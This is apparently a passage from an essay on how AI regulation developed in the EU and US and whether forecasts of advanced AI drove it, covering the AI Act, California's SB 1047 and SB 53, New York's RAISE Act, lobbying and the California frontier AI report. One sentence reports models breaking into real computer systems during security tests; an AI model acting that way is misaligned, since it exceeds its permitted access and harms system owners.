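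The Commission did not justify this omission by saying that powerful general-purpose models were far off. It said it wanted a definition of AI that was as "future proof" as possible, which suggests it thought it had covered what was coming. GPT-3 had been available to selected users for ten months, but the now common term for such systems, "foundation model", appeared only that August. The omission looks like institutional ignorance, since researchers knew about the models but the law's drafters had not recognised their importance. An earlier belief that advanced AI was far off may have contributed. In 2019 the Commission's expert group had mentioned general AI in a footnote as a possible long-term concern that many people considered unrealistic. But that footnote is weak evidence of why officials left out models that already existed.

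Governments noticed the gap before ChatGPT. France proposed duties for general-purpose systems in May 2022, while it chaired the talks among member states. The member states agreed on a version of these duties on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT's release, which was too soon for the release to have been the cause. But ChatGPT made the subject urgent. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the law called for a world summit on very powerful AI, saying that the technology was advancing faster than policymakers had expected. In June the Parliament voted for separate duties for foundation models.

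The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also assess and reduce serious dangers and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, a much shorter lag than for Europe's rules on social media.

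### What moved legislators?

| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | President Trump revokes the order in January 2025 |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047, requiring safety precautions for the largest models | Governor Newsom vetoes it |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
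| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| July 2026 | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| December 2026 | Three federal proposals | Pending |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for reports. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits.

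All three federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's proposal would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In June 2026, without waiting for Congress, the executive branch used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare reported that October.

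The large surveys cannot have prompted the first measures. Grace and colleagues collected the answers to their 2023 survey in October, after the European Parliament had voted and just before Biden signed his order, and published the results in January 2024. Legislators did hear shorter estimates from individual scientists. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, told a Senate committee that human-level AI, which he had once thought decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law on the subject, so it fails the third test, which is whether policy moved when the estimate shortened. The European Parliament comes closer to passing, because its members gave the speed of progress as a reason to act.

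ChatGPT makes the European evidence hard to interpret, much as the ozone hole did for CFCs, because it both shortened people's estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and let legislators see what the technology could already do. The second effect probably mattered more, since forecasts of human-level AI had existed for a decade without producing any rules. Even so, better technology does not automatically bring political attention. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had predicted 2025's test scores fairly accurately had expected the public to pay more attention to AI than it did.

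Incidents so far explain little of why advanced AI has been regulated. California, New York and the European Union had already adopted their rules when Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The disclosures may have helped the later federal proposals, which are not yet law.

### China, lobbying and thin evidence

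American opponents of AI regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. A shorter forecast does not weaken the argument about China and may strengthen it, because falling behind matters more if advanced AI is close. Shorter forecasts can therefore make a government less willing to regulate, an effect the third test does not account for.

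Companies also lobbied against particular rules. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published the next year. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as France's Mistral, but the binding duties survived. In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million before the governor signed the final deal. Lobbying weakened some rules, but the industry does not always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on most state regulation of AI.

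Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. He objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He did not argue that the danger was distant, and he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

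The group answered with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which addresses what an international panel of scientists had called the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for proof may leave society unprepared. There was already good evidence of scams and biased decisions. For AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control over AI, the evidence was growing but unclear, and some experts thought serious harm was decades away while others thought it could come within months. Bommasani and colleagues recommended rules that would produce evidence, including public disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, without trying to settle when serious harm would come. SB 53 adopted all three, but not the outside evaluation they also favoured.

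### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

Bommasani and colleagues drew on three histories to argue for acting early.

- **The internet.** In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10% of all connected computers within a day. They argue that policymakers had missed an early chance to build in security, and that the flaws then became too entrenched to remove.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies hid their own evidence of harm while publicly casting doubt on independent research. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a mild one-line warning, and weak federal law later overrode stronger state measures.
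- **Oil.** Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the industry's misleading public statements on global warming that outsiders should check what companies say about risk.

The tobacco case supports their recommendations best, because disclosure would have given smokers and legislators facts they lacked. The oil case is weaker support, because officials already knew most of what outside checks would have revealed about the climate.

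Some commenters on the draft said the comparison was unfair to AI companies, many of which publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they do not assume AI companies have the same motives, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises. A legal duty to publish would matter most if a company no longer wanted to publish.

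In a review of the draft, the Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, argued that the missed opportunity to secure the internet was imaginary. It said that in the mid-1970s no personal computers were in ordinary use, and nobody intended a research network to become a worldwide public medium. It also argued that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the network's problems, and that telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue.

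This criticism is largely convincing. The final version still says that researchers had found the weaknesses "decades earlier", but the article it cites is from 1976, only 12 years before the worm. It also puts the cost of the missed opportunity at "millions of dollars annually", but then estimates consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of national output, which would be more than $250 billion a year. But the critics go too far in suggesting that nobody could have acted. Engineers published the internet's basic design in 1974, so they were already making choices that later users would inherit.

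The Internet Governance Project favored regulating particular uses of AI, such as flight control, and saw nothing new in the dangers the draft listed. The final version, published three months later, added evidence harder to dismiss, including a test on which an OpenAI model did better than 94% of expert virologists.

The project also argues that nobody can usefully anticipate a technology's effects more than three or four years ahead. On that view, the White House was right not to regulate general AI in 2016. Measured from the end of 2026, Patel's date of 2030 is about at this limit, and the expert panel's date of 2050 is 20 years past it. So even someone who opposes anticipatory governance needs a forecast of when general AI will arrive to decide whether it is too early to act.
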